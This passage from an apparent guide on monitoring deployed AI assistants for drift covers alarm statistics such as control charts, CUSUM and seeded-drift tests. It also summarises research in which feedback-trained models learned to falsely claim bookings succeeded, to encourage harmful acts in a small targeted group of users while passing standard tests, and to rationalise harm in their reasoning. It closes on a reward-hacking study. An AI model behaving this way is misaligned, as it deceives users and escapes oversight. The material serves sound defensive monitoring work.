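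The larger problem for detecting goal drift is that the index counts consistency as a sign of health. Suppose an agent has come to give almost every customer the same answer. It answers equivalent inputs in very similar ways, follows the same reasoning, and calls the same tools in the same order with much the same parameters, and its answers hardly vary in length. Once the agent had settled into this habit, six of the twelve measures would score it highly. The index doesn't measure whether an answer fits the customer. Its measure of how far agents keep to their own kind of task resembles responsiveness, but concerns only which agent does the work.

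While the habit is forming, the score depends on the baseline each measure uses. Rath describes the measure for tool choice as a comparison across sliding windows. In the constructed example, the stability index reaches 0.72 against the early period but never exceeds about 0.0003 between one week and the next. Comparing only neighbouring windows would therefore make the assistant look almost perfectly stable throughout.

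Rath's list of twelve measures is still a useful guide to what an operator of several agents might record. If the operator charted each measure separately, beside its value in a reviewed reference period, a sharp rise in similarity would show up as a change instead of an improvement.

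## Reading the pattern of user responses

Entropy and distance measure what a system does, but not whether the people it serves are better or worse off. Users' responses provide some of that information, but averaging them into a single rating loses most of it.

### What responses show beyond the average

On a five-star scale, an average of 4.0 could mean that everyone gives four stars, or that three-quarters of users give five stars and a quarter give one. With thumbs ratings, the average shows what share of raters were unhappy, so the spread adds no information. The retailer in the constructed example therefore has to look for differences between groups, such as case types or new and returning customers. It should also track how many customers leave a rating, since the average can rise because unhappy customers stop leaving ratings.

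Repeat contacts are often more informative than ratings. Suppose 60% of customers with an unsolved problem get in touch again within two weeks. As unsolved problems rise from 2,900 to 4,200 a week, repeat contacts rise from 1,740 to 2,520, even though the rating is improving. But customers can give up. If the share who get in touch again fell to 41% by the end of the year, the retailer would see about 1,720 repeat contacts a week and might conclude that nothing had changed.

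Customers sometimes correct the assistant mid-conversation ("no, I asked for a repair"), and staff sometimes reverse its decisions. Corrections and reversals each point to a particular reply, so they help an investigator more than a rating of the whole conversation does. But staff have to check a decision before they can reverse it, so reversals become rarer when staff are busy. Complaints are rarer still, and come mostly from people with the time and confidence to complain. They are worth reading one by one, because a complaint can describe a kind of harm that nobody had thought to count.

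Length of use is the hardest signal to interpret because its meaning depends on the setting. Nie and colleagues count a reply within ten minutes as a good sign when someone is chatting with one of Meta's characters, but a customer who is still typing to a support desk after ten minutes probably still has a problem.

A delayed check tests whether the promised result happened, without relying on the customer's opinion. If the assistant tells a customer that a refund is on its way, the payment system should show it within days, and the retailer can automatically match each promise to a payment. For repairs, the retailer could phone a small random sample of customers to ask whether the work was done. Such a check would have caught the uncancelled flights in Kongsilp's simulation.

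### Keeping some signals out of training

A response is a much weaker warning once the system has been trained to produce it. Nie and colleagues built models that predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, and decided against using them directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. They had found four biases:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up when a character asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the prediction favours long answers over useful questions.
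- Users tend to give a thumbs-up as they say goodbye, when flattery is common. The researchers link this to the sycophancy problem in ChatGPT.
- Some uses, such as romantic role-play, have a different ratio of good to bad ratings from others, so a model can predict ratings by recognising the use instead of judging the reply.
- The prediction depends too much on how satisfied the user already seemed before the reply.

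Meta gave these predictions a smaller role, using them to help rank candidate replies when it selected training examples. In a small study, their scores agreed closely with those of the main reward model and trended upwards from version 7 to version 12, the version that reduced engagement. They would have been a poor check on the reward model, because they rated replies in much the same way.

Meta also kept the conversations it used for evaluation separate from those it used for training. That protects against overfitting, where a model does well only on cases like those it has seen. But a reply that misleads every customer in the same way would still score well, because new customers will reward a false promise as readily as the old ones did. To catch such replies, an operator also needs a signal that doesn't depend on customers' reactions.

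The retailer could tune its assistant on thumbs-up ratings and reserve repeat contacts, complaints and delayed checks for monitoring. It would also have to stop its engineers from choosing the version with the fewest repeat contacts each week. Choosing versions this way would make repeat contacts a target too, because selection by people pushes a system towards a score much as training does.

### An experiment with simulated users

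Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model trains on ratings that users can be tricked into giving. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and then trained on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations. The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped improving. There were four settings:

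- In therapy-style conversations, users described a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and rewarded encouragement.
- In booking conversations, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful and gave better ratings later if they had gone ahead.
- In political conversations, users rewarded agreement with their views.

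Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In the therapy setting, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence. In the booking setting, users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

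The researchers then made most therapy users give sensible ratings, so only a small share rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when this share was 2%, the model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions originally hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without those hints. The model therefore needed some cue that correlated with the ratings, and almost any cue might do.

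Standard tests often failed to detect the change. Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on two public tests for sycophancy and one for toxicity, and many scored about the same as before training. The therapy model trained with 2% of users rewarding harm showed no difference in its scores. General tests contain few, if any, of the cues that trigger the behaviour, so they mostly measure how the model treats the other 98% of users.

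The two remedies tested had mixed results. Adding safety training data, even up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, but it improved test scores. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

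The models' written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. When asked to reason before answering, a therapy model nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. A monitor that reads reasoning should therefore compare the stated reason with the reply.

These results depend heavily on the simulated users, which were small language models prompted so that some would reward harm. The experiment therefore can't show how many real people would do so. Williams and colleagues admit that the advice setting is unrealistic, and conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. They argue that the 2% result makes realism less important, since a few real users who rate this way could be enough. This is plausible, but it assumes that real users reveal who they are as clearly as the simulated ones did. Similar harm emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters,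 but all the models tested are now well out of date.

El and Zou (2025) later extended the idea to other kinds of approval in *Moloch's Bargain*, training two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that a simulated audience would prefer. Harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. The share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model but fell for the other. Real people preferred one trained model's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 choices, so gains in approval from training on a simulated audience can carry over to humans.

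Some of the increases are weak evidence of hidden harm. One model's rate of misleading sales pitches rose by 57% while its sales hardly changed, but the rise was only from 0.9% to 1.4%. If each of the 1,024 test products had one pitch, about nine pitches were misleading before training and fifteen after, and chance could explain the difference.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), which tested newer models, found that a model's ranking for manipulation on one task didn't predict its ranking on another. Rates also varied widely with the wording of the prompt, and the highest rates occurred only when the instructions openly permitted manipulation. A model that passed someone else's manipulation test therefore can't be assumed to behave well at an operator's own support desk.

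### A small group in a large average

A second hypothetical case shows how little an overall figure would reveal. Suppose 2% of the retailer's customers write that they are in a hurry. After several rounds of tuning, the assistant starts telling most of them that a refund has gone through when it hasn't. These customers rate the chat immediately and leave. Here, a "problem response" is a false confirmation of a refund.

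| Constructed figures | Hurried customers (2%) | Other customers (98%) | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem responses before | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Problem responses after | 80% | 1% | 2.6% |
| Approval before | 70% | 80% | 79.8% |
| Approval after | 95% | 80% | 80.3% |

The overall figures are averages weighted by group size. For problem responses after the change, the calculation is 0.02 × 80 + 0.98 × 1 = 2.6, and for approval it is 0.02 × 95 + 0.98 × 80 = 80.3. The approval rating rises by half a point, so a performance alert that fires only when the rating falls below a limit would not fire. People probably wouldn't notice the rise either, because a weekly rating based on all 10,000 conversations has a standard error of 0.4 points.

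A staff member who reads 200 random conversations would find, on average, two problem responses before the change and five after it. If the retailer investigates whenever a review finds at least five, about 5% of reviews would trigger an investigation even if nothing had changed. The same rule would miss the real change 41% of the time.

If the reader instead took 200 conversations with hurried customers, about 160 would contain a false promise, compared with two before. Even ten conversations would be enough, since about eight would contain one.

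A labeller that could recognise these promises across all 10,000 conversations would find that the weekly count rose from 100 to 258, far too large a rise to be due to chance. But the population stability index for the two categories, problem and no problem, would be only 0.015, well below the usual limit of 0.10. An operator who relied on that limit would dismiss the change even with perfect labels.

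### Searching for a group nobody has named

The retailer doesn't know in advance that it should check hurried customers, but it can still learn much more from 200 conversations by counting problem responses separately for each group of customers. It could sort customers into 50 groups of equal size, read four conversations from each, and investigate any group with two or more problem responses. If nothing had changed, it would still investigate a group in about 3% of reviews. If one of the groups consisted of the hurried customers, it would detect the change 97% of the time.

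This works only if the grouping matches the cue the assistant has learned. If the retailer groups customers by region and hurried customers are spread evenly across regions, the chance of detection drops to about 18%. The retailer should therefore try several groupings, including some based on how customers write and what they disclose about themselves. Each extra grouping adds false alarms, so the retailer should check any group that stands out with a second sample before drawing conclusions.

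Disagreement between signals can narrow the search. Among hurried customers, approval rises to 95% while most promised refunds never appear in the payment system. The combination of a happy customer and a missing refund is much more suspicious than either alone. Ratings on their own would be of little use for such a small group, because if 2% of customers leave one, hurried customers would supply only about four a week.

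The retailer can also test whether the assistant responds differently to different customers with the same problem. Williams and colleagues compared their model's replies to nearly identical messages that differed only in the user's character traits. The retailer could take archived complaints and run each one 20 times with and 20 times without an added line such as "I'm in a rush" or "I'm not good with computers". A large difference between the two sets of replies would show that the assistant reacts to the added line. This tests only the cues that somebody thinks of, but it can reveal a problem before any real customer is harmed.

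The conversations used for the retuning are also worth checking, because they contain whatever cues the assistant learned from. Williams and colleagues point out that only the party doing the training can do this. In their experiments, a language-model judge recognised the open encouragement in the therapy setting but could miss the subtler steering in the booking and advice settings, so reviewers also need to compare the conversations with records of what happened.

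### Evidence from real conversations

Clustering can reveal groups that nobody thought to define. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used it to study 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The lead researcher works at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, hand over their moral judgements, or let the assistant make decisions that should reflect their own values. They called this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows whether the harm occurred.

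A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the severity of the rest and wrote short descriptions of what the user and the assistant did. The researchers converted the descriptions into embeddings, clustered them, and had a model summarise each cluster. In tests against human labels, the screening kept almost 90% of the conversations it should have kept. More than 95% of severity ratings came within one level of the human rating, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

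The most common severe type was potential for false beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a random sample of 200 conversations has only a 14% chance of including at least one. But the risk was concentrated in certain topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% in software development. Software development made up about 40% of use, so an average over all conversations would largely reflect how well the assistant helps programmers.

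Some conversations also showed signs that harm had taken place. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and in 0.018% they appeared to have taken actions inconsistent with their own values. These figures are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets following advice may never come back to say so.

The analysis of approval used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average where users had adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted against their own values or made judgements they didn't really hold. One explanation is that ratings fall only when users recognise that something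 has gone wrong. But the comparison can't show how the same users would have rated a better reply, and people who leave ratings differ from people who don't.

In the rated sample, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. A changing mix of topics explains only part of the increase, because rates also rose within the riskiest topics. But the people who leave ratings may also have changed. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may leave ratings to complain about them, so other kinds of conversation would make up more of the sample. An operator who sees a similar trend in its own feedback should check it against a random sample of all conversations before attributing the trend to the system.

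### The cost to privacy

Checking whether an assistant harms particular groups requires learning more about its users. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300 conversations. Labelling these conversations helps to check how an assistant treats people in distress, but it also creates a list of people who are easy to exploit. If the retailer used the labels in tuning, it would give the assistant the information it needs to target those people.

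The researchers worked from cluster summaries with paraphrased quotations and did not view user data without permission. This made the results less precise, because the summaries didn't always match the underlying conversations. Privacy rules also restricted them to single conversations, so they could not follow a user over time. Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited period, they had to study the trend in rated conversations, which are a self-selected sample.

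The retailer could take similar precautions, such as storing weekly counts instead of customer profiles and refusing to report on very small groups. The limit on small groups would slow detection. If a group makes up 2% of customers and produces 200 conversations a week, a rule against reporting on fewer than 500 conversations would delay the first result until the third week. Where possible, it is better to match refund promises to payments than to monitor groups of customers, because matching uses data the retailer already holds and doesn't require anyone to decide which customers are vulnerable.

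### Users who like the change

Higher approval could also mean that users prefer the new behaviour and that the operator is wrong about what they need. Some customers may prefer a discount to a repaired kettle. Sharma and colleagues accept a version of this objection. They don't regard deference as harmful in itself, since people reasonably defer to doctors, and they acknowledge that their findings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

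Approval is evidence of what users want only if they would still approve knowing what had happened. The hurried customers' 95% approval depends on their believing in a refund that doesn't exist, so the retailer can't use it to judge what they want. Approval from the customers who took discounts is harder to interpret. The retailer could ask a sample of them two weeks later, once they know whether the problem is solved, if they would choose the discount again. If most say yes, the retailer should reconsider its goal before correcting the assistant.

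Even when a user's preference is informed, the system may have helped shape it. Carroll, who co-led the simulated-user experiment, had earlier studied this problem in recommender systems, which choose what people see online. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. A recommender that maximises engagement over a long period therefore has an incentive to move users towards those preferences. Engagement figures will not show this shift, because they measure how well the content suits users' current preferences.

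Their proposal is to judge the same content by the preferences that users would otherwise have had:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here $x_t$ describes the item a user chose at time $t$, $u_t$ describes the user's preferences at that time, and the product of the two is the user's engagement. The preferences used for comparison are $u_t^{\text{safe}}$. A large $D$ means that the content suits the preferences the system has shaped much better than it would have suited the comparison preferences. The researchers tried two comparisons. One was the user's initial preferences, and the other was the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that picks at random. They call the changes under the random recommender "natural" shifts.

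They tested this on simulated users, whose preferences moved towards whatever they expected the recommender to offer.

| Recommender | Engagement, by current preferences | By initial preferences | By "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, also trained on the two comparisons | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

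The long-term recommender did best on engagement, but its choices had no value when judged by users' initial preferences. Training it on the comparisons as well reduced its engagement by about 30% and largely removed the problem. In practice, nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices. The model correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but underestimated how far the unpenalised one had shifted users' preferences. It estimated the value of the unpenalised recommender's choices by initial preferences at 1.28, when the true value was −0.08.

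Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that the recommender would benefit from shifting users' preferences. It therefore shows that the problem is possible, but not that it is common. Neither comparison is neutral. Comparing users with their initial preferences counts everything they learn as a deviation, and the random recommender used in the other comparison also influences people.

The same process can corrupt an operator's reference behaviour. In another constructed case, 10% of the retailer's customers open by asking for money off. The assistant gives a discount to 65% of them and to 15% of everyone else, so discounts make up 20% of resolutions. Customers tell each other about the discounts, and a year later 40% open by asking for one. Discounts now make up 35% of resolutions, although the assistant treats each kind of request exactly as before. A case-by-case comparison with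 the trusted policy gives a distance of zero, so the retailer would attribute the change to input shift. The inputs did shift, but the assistant's discounts caused it. If the retailer also updates its reference period each month, the new mix of requests soon becomes the baseline.

A lasting control group can separate the two explanations. The retailer could randomly assign 5% of customers to the trusted policy and keep them there all year. If the share asking for discounts stays near 10% in that group and reaches 40% among the others, the difference comes from the assistant. With about 500 conversations a week in the control group, its share would have a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. The comparison would understate the effect if customers in the control group heard about the discounts from friends. Some customers would also have an older assistant for a year.

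## Setting alarm thresholds and testing them

Entropy, distance and repeat contacts vary from week to week even when an assistant hasn't changed. Operators need an alarm rule that sets how large a shift has to be, or how long it has to last, before somebody investigates.

### False alarms, missed drift and delay

A false alarm is an alarm that goes off when nothing has changed. Missed drift is a real change that sets off no alarm, and detection delay is the time between the start of a real change and the alarm. When monitoring runs continuously, missed drift is mostly a problem of long delays, since a rule that takes three years to react has in practice missed the drift.

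Most alarm rules come from factories. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched the first modern control chart, a plot of a measurement over time with limits above and below it, in 1924. NIST's *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a chapter of its statistics handbook, evaluates charts by their average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. A good rule has a long average run length while nothing has changed and a short one after a change.

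The average number of readings between false alarms can make a threshold seem safer than it is, because false alarms come at random and many come early. SigmaXL, a statistics software company, simulated a rule that averaged about 370 readings between false alarms and found that half of the alarms came within 255 readings.

A tighter limit shortens the delay but causes more false alarms, so the choice depends on how much harm each does. According to Oregon State University Extension, control charts were invented mainly for economic reasons, because chasing false alarms wastes time and resources. For the retailer, a false alarm takes up staff time, while every week of delay leaves more customers with unsolved problems.

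### A fixed limit at three standard deviations

The simplest rule is to raise an alarm when a new weekly figure is more than three standard deviations from the average, with both the average and the standard deviation calculated from the reference period. NIST describes a first phase in which the operator calculates trial limits from past data, investigates any points outside them, discards some if necessary and recalculates the limits. In the second phase, the operator applies the finished limits to new data.

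If the weekly figures are independent and normally distributed, 0.27% of them fall outside the limits by chance. That is an average of one false alarm every 370 readings, or about one every seven years. With daily figures, the same rule gives a false alarm about once a year.

The standard deviation has to reflect how much the figure varies from week to week. Suppose the support assistant's entropy averages 2.23 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.04. With 10,000 conversations a week, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.005 bits. The rest comes from sales, holidays and other ordinary changes in what customers ask. If the retailer calculated its limits from sampling error, the alarm would go off in about 70% of weeks even if the assistant hadn't changed.

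Short reference periods cause a milder version of this problem. If ten weeks of data give a standard deviation that is a fifth too low, the actual limits are at 2.4 standard deviations and false alarms come every 61 weeks on average.

A fixed limit is slow to detect small changes because it uses only one week's reading at a time. A lasting shift of one standard deviation takes about 44 readings to detect on average. Operators can add the Western Electric rules, which also flag patterns such as eight points in a row on the same side of the average. These rules speed up detection, but NIST warns that they produce a false alarm about once every 92 readings.

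NIST also points out that a process that is "in control" is predictable but may still be unacceptable, so an assistant can stay within the limits and still solve too few problems.

### A cumulative sum

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations that point in the same direction. To watch for narrowing, let $z_t$ be the number of standard deviations by which entropy in week $t$ is below its reference average. The running total is

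$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

and the alarm goes off when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $k$ is the deviation that the operator is willing to ignore each week. Ordinary variation therefore tends to pull the total back towards zero, while a lasting change makes it grow. Because the total can't go below zero, a long run of good weeks doesn't hide a later decline.

NIST suggests setting $k$ to half the shift that the operator wants to detect, and $h$ to about 4 or 5. To detect a shift of one standard deviation, $k$ is 0.5. If nothing has changed, a total that tracks shifts in one direction then gives a false alarm every 336 readings on average when $h$ is 4, and every 930 when $h$ is 5. An operator who also wants to detect widening needs a second total for rises in entropy. When $h$ is 5, the two totals together give a false alarm about every 465 readings.

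SigmaXL compared the two rules at the same false-alarm rate. On average, the CUSUM detected a shift of one standard deviation in about 10 readings, compared with 44 for the fixed limit.

The fixed limit can detect large, sudden changes faster than a CUSUM. In a worked example from NIST, a measurement that has averaged 325 jumps by more than five standard deviations, to 328.33, at the thirteenth reading. The CUSUM reaches only 3.01 at that reading, below its limit of about 4.2, and triggers the alarm at the fourteenth. A fixed limit at three standard deviations would have triggered it at the thirteenth. Many operators will therefore want a fixed limit for sudden changes and a CUSUM for slow ones.

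### Slow drift in the support example

Suppose the assistant's entropy falls by 0.01 bits a week, a quarter of its standard deviation. This is the average rate in the constructed example, where entropy fell from 2.23 to 1.72 bits in about fifty weeks. Ignoring noise, a fixed limit at three standard deviations is 0.12 bits below the average, so entropy reaches it in week 12. A CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5 fires in week 8:

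| Week | Fall in entropy, in standard deviations | After subtracting the allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 7 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 5.25 |

When the CUSUM fires, entropy is only two standard deviations below average. A fixed limit at two standard deviations would also fire in week 8, but it would give a false alarm about every 44 weeks, compared with every 930 for the CUSUM. The CUSUM's advantage grows as the drift gets slower. At half the speed, the CUSUM fires in week 13 and the fixed limit in week 24.

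Noise in real data helps the fixed limit more than the CUSUM, because a single unusually low week is enough to cross the limit. With normally distributed noise, the fixed limit has a 50% chance of raising an alarm by week 9, and the CUSUM's lead shrinks to roughly two weeks. *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024) provides a free software package that calculates run lengths under both gradual drift and sudden shifts.

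The steady fall is also a simplification. If retuning multiplies the odds of a discount by the same amount each week, entropy hardly falls at first, so the CUSUM doesn't fire until week 22 and the fixed limit doesn't fire until week 27. The retailer would do better to chart the share of discounts, and that choice matters more here than the choice between the two rules. If the share ordinarily varies with a standard deviation of two percentage points, a CUSUM on it fires in week 7 and a fixed limit in week 10. By week 7, about 550 customers have left with a problem that the original assistant would have solved, compared with about 5,500 by week 22.

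### Why a rolling reference can hide drift

Some operators compare each week with an average of recent weeks, so that they don't have to update the reference when products or seasons change. This works badly for slow drift, because the reference drifts too. An average of the previous four weeks lags the current week by two and a half weeks, so if entropy falls by 0.01 bits a week, the gap settles at 0.025 bits. It never reaches the fixed limit of 0.12 bits, however far entropy falls.

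Noise would push a week over that limit only about once in 60 weeks. The CUSUM does little better, because the gap is 0.625 standard deviations and subtracting the allowance leaves only 0.125 to add each week. Ignoring noise, the total passes 5 in week 43.

A longer window makes the gap larger, but it would have to cover 23 weeks for the gap to reach 0.12 bits. The retailer could instead leave a delay between the reference period and the present. If it compared this week with a four-week average that ended 13 weeks earlier, the gap would grow to 0.145 bits.

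In a business that changes a lot, a rolling reference is still useful for detecting sudden breaks, such as a faulty release. But the retailer also needs a fixed reference, which it should replace only after people have reviewed and accepted the newer behaviour.

### Tests that allow constant checking

The false-alarm rate of an ordinary significance test holds only if the operator looks at the data once. If the retailer runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on each week's new data, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Dolin and colleagues want statistically valid monitoring to become standard for deployed medical models, and weekly testing of this kind would be unlikely to meet that standard.

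Tests that stay valid under continuous checking work like a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and updates it every week:

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,e^{z_t - 1/2}$$

This version looks for a shift of one standard deviation. If nothing has changed and the weekly figures are independent and normal, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the stake is not expected to grow. Ville's inequality then implies that the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An operator who raises the alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the test, no matter how often anyone checks.

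This test is closely related to the CUSUM. Each week, the logarithm of the stake changes by $z_t - 0.5$, the same amount that the CUSUM adds to its total. Unlike the logarithm of the stake, the CUSUM's total can't fall below zero, so the CUSUM can respond quickly to a change whenever it happens, but it will eventually give a false alarm.

Without that floor, quiet weeks before the drift delay the alarm. If the drift in the example begins in the first week, the stake passes 20 in week 7, a week before the CUSUM fires. If 20 quiet weeks come first, the stake shrinks to less than 0.0001, and the alarm comes 12 weeks after the drift begins. The test therefore suits a trial period after each release, when the retailer can start a new bet. However, each new bet brings its own 5% risk of a false alarm, and the guarantee, like the other rules, depends on having the right average and standard deviation.

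### Alarms for too little variation

The rules so far look for a figure that has moved. A further control-chart rule looks for one that has become too steady, and raises an alarm after fifteen points in a row within one standard deviation of the average. Each point has a 68% chance of being that close, so the chance for a given fifteen points is

$$0.683^{15} \approx 0.003$$

or about 0.3%. An operator who checks every new stretch of fifteen will get a false alarm about once in 960 readings.

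Too little variation may mean that the assistant no longer responds to the details of each case. An assistant that offers everyone the same mix of resolutions will produce much the same weekly share of each, whether customers bring broken kettles or late deliveries. If the share of discounts used to vary by two percentage points because the cases varied, it might now vary by only the 0.4 points that sampling error produces, even if the average has not changed. Competition economists apply the same reasoning when they treat unusually steady prices as a possible sign of a cartel.

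The signal also has several innocent causes:

- The reference period included an unusually turbulent season, so the standard deviation was too high from the start.
- The retailer now samples more conversations each week, which reduces sampling error.
- Somebody changed the dashboard to plot a four-week average, which roughly halves the variation.
- A broken data feed repeats last week's figure.
- Customers have brought a more stable mix of cases than usual.
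- Staff have fixed a real cause of inconsistency, such as two conflicting refund policies.

Operators can rule out some of these quickly by checking the sample size and recalculating the figure from raw records. They can test for a loss of responsiveness by comparing resolutions across case types.

The rule is slow because it needs at least fifteen readings, and if the true standard deviation halves, the chance that the first fifteen all fall close enough to the average is only about 50%. With weekly figures, the delay is several months, so the rule is better suited to daily figures, provided the operator allows for differences between weekdays and weekends.

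### Many alarms, and drift that is rare

Each extra signal is another opportunity for a false alarm. If the retailer watches twenty independent signals, each with a limit at three standard deviations, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is

$$1 - 0.9973^{20} \approx 5.3\%$$

That comes to nearly three false alarms a year. A separate chart for each of the 100 combinations of case type and resolution would raise the chance of at least one false alarm to 24% a week.

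With twenty signals, widening the limits to about 3.8 standard deviations brings the overall false-alarm rate back down to near 0.27% a week, but the slow fall in entropy would then reach its limit in week 16 instead of week 12. Another option is to wait until two signals give an alarm in the same week, which independent signals would do by chance only about once in fourteen years. This would miss drift that affects only one signal, such as false refund promises to a small group.

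These calculations overstate the number of weeks with a false alarm if the signals move together. A rise in discounts changes the discount share, the entropy and the stability index at once, so three alarms from these signals are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. It makes sense to put alarms on a few signals that measure different things and keep the rest for investigation.

Even a good alarm is usually wrong if drift is rare. Suppose a company runs 1,000 systems, of which 10 are drifting, and its monitor detects 80% of drifting systems but also flags 5% of healthy ones. It will flag 8 drifting systems and about 50 healthy ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

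$$\frac{8}{8 + 49.5} \approx 14\%$$

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.27% would raise that share to 75% if detection stayed at 80%, though in practice a stricter limit usually detects less. Adding a second check with the same error rates as the first would instead raise the share to about 72%, but would miss another one or two of the drifting systems. The second check has to use different evidence, because if the retailer recalculates entropy from the same conversations, any unusual week that caused the first alarm will also cause the second.

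If a monitor had the 35% false-alarm rate of the weakest automated judge in *RH-Detect*, fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct, even if it caught all 10 drifting systems. But a monitor can still be useful when most of its alarms are false. The monitor in the original example narrows 1,000 systems down to about 58 that need attention, which could be well worthwhile if checking each one takes an hour.

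The calculation depends on the share of systems that are drifting, which nobody knows. An operator with a single assistant can instead estimate it from how many past versions turned out to have drifted, but the estimate will be rough if there are only a handful of versions.

### Testing a monitor with seeded drift

The run lengths above depend on assumptions about noise that may not hold for real conversations. Before relying on a monitor, an operator can test it with seeded drift, by mixing known drifted behaviour into past logs and checking whether the monitor detects it.

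The retailer would start with logs from a period that people have reviewed. It could then tune a test copy of the assistant to give too many discounts, run it on archived cases and replace some of the original replies with the copy's. Replacing conversations rather than adding them keeps the weekly volume and mix of cases the same, so the monitor can't detect the drift from a change in either. The seeded conversations should go in before labelling so that the test also covers the labeller, since the rest of the monitor is useless if the labeller fails to recognise the drifted behaviour.

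The test should cover several rates of drift. Suppose the share of discounts has a standard deviation of two points, and the retailer replaces some of the conversations that ended in another resolution. If the noise is normal and each week is independent, the average delay should be roughly as follows:

| Conversations replaced by discounts | Fixed limit at three standard deviations | CUSUM with allowance 0.5 and limit 5 |
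|---|---|---|
| 1% | 161 weeks | 38 weeks |
| 2% | 44 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 5% | 3.2 weeks | 3.1 weeks |
| 10% | 1.0 weeks | 1.7 weeks |

Much longer delays in the actual test would suggest a problem with the labels or the reference. Much shorter delays might mean the seeded conversations are too easy to recognise, for example because they all use the same phrase.

For each rate, the retailer should record how often the monitor detects the drift within a useful time, such as eight weeks, and how long detection takes. An average delay that includes only the successful runs would make a poor monitor look fast. The drift should begin in a different week in each run, so that one unusual week doesn't decide the result. Some runs should increase the drift gradually and others introduce it all at once, since a monitor with a rolling reference may detect sudden drift but miss gradual drift.

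The retailer also needs to run the monitor on logs without seeded drift, to count false alarms. Even if 50 clean weeks produce none, the true rate could be as high as 6% a week. Similarly, a monitor that finds 18 of 20 seeded cases could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Shuffling the clean weeks to make more test runs would help little with the false-alarm rate, because real weeks aren't independent and shuffling separates weeks that belong together. A holiday, for instance, can affect several weeks in a row, and a CUSUM can add up those effects into an alarm.

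Some kinds of drift should stay hidden from the people who set the thresholds. The retailer could use excessive discounts and swapped resolutions to choose its signals and limits. It could then test the finished monitor once on false refund promises to hurried customers and on missing follow-up checks after repairs. If it adjusts the monitor after seeing those results, it needs new kinds of drift for the next test. Otherwise the monitor may detect only the examples its designers had seen. In Pan and colleagues' benchmark, success on one task did not guarantee success on another.

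A monitor that misses drift planted in its own logs will probably miss similar drift in deployment. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the monitor can detect the kinds of drift the testers thought to create.

### Predicting when reward hacking begins

An operator who saves effort by monitoring only the systems that show some tendency to misbehave in initial tests may miss others that misbehave later. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, October 2026), a study of when language models begin to hack their rewards during training, supports this concern. The study covers 325 reinforcement-learning runs under 33 training recipes, which differed in the starting model, the order of the problems, the number of attempts at each problem and other settings.

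The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen3, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. In most runs, the instructions named a test function without showing it. A model could write its own, easier version and earn full reward without solving the problem. In the other runs, a program could earn full reward by handling only the examples in the question. The researchers defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts were hacks.

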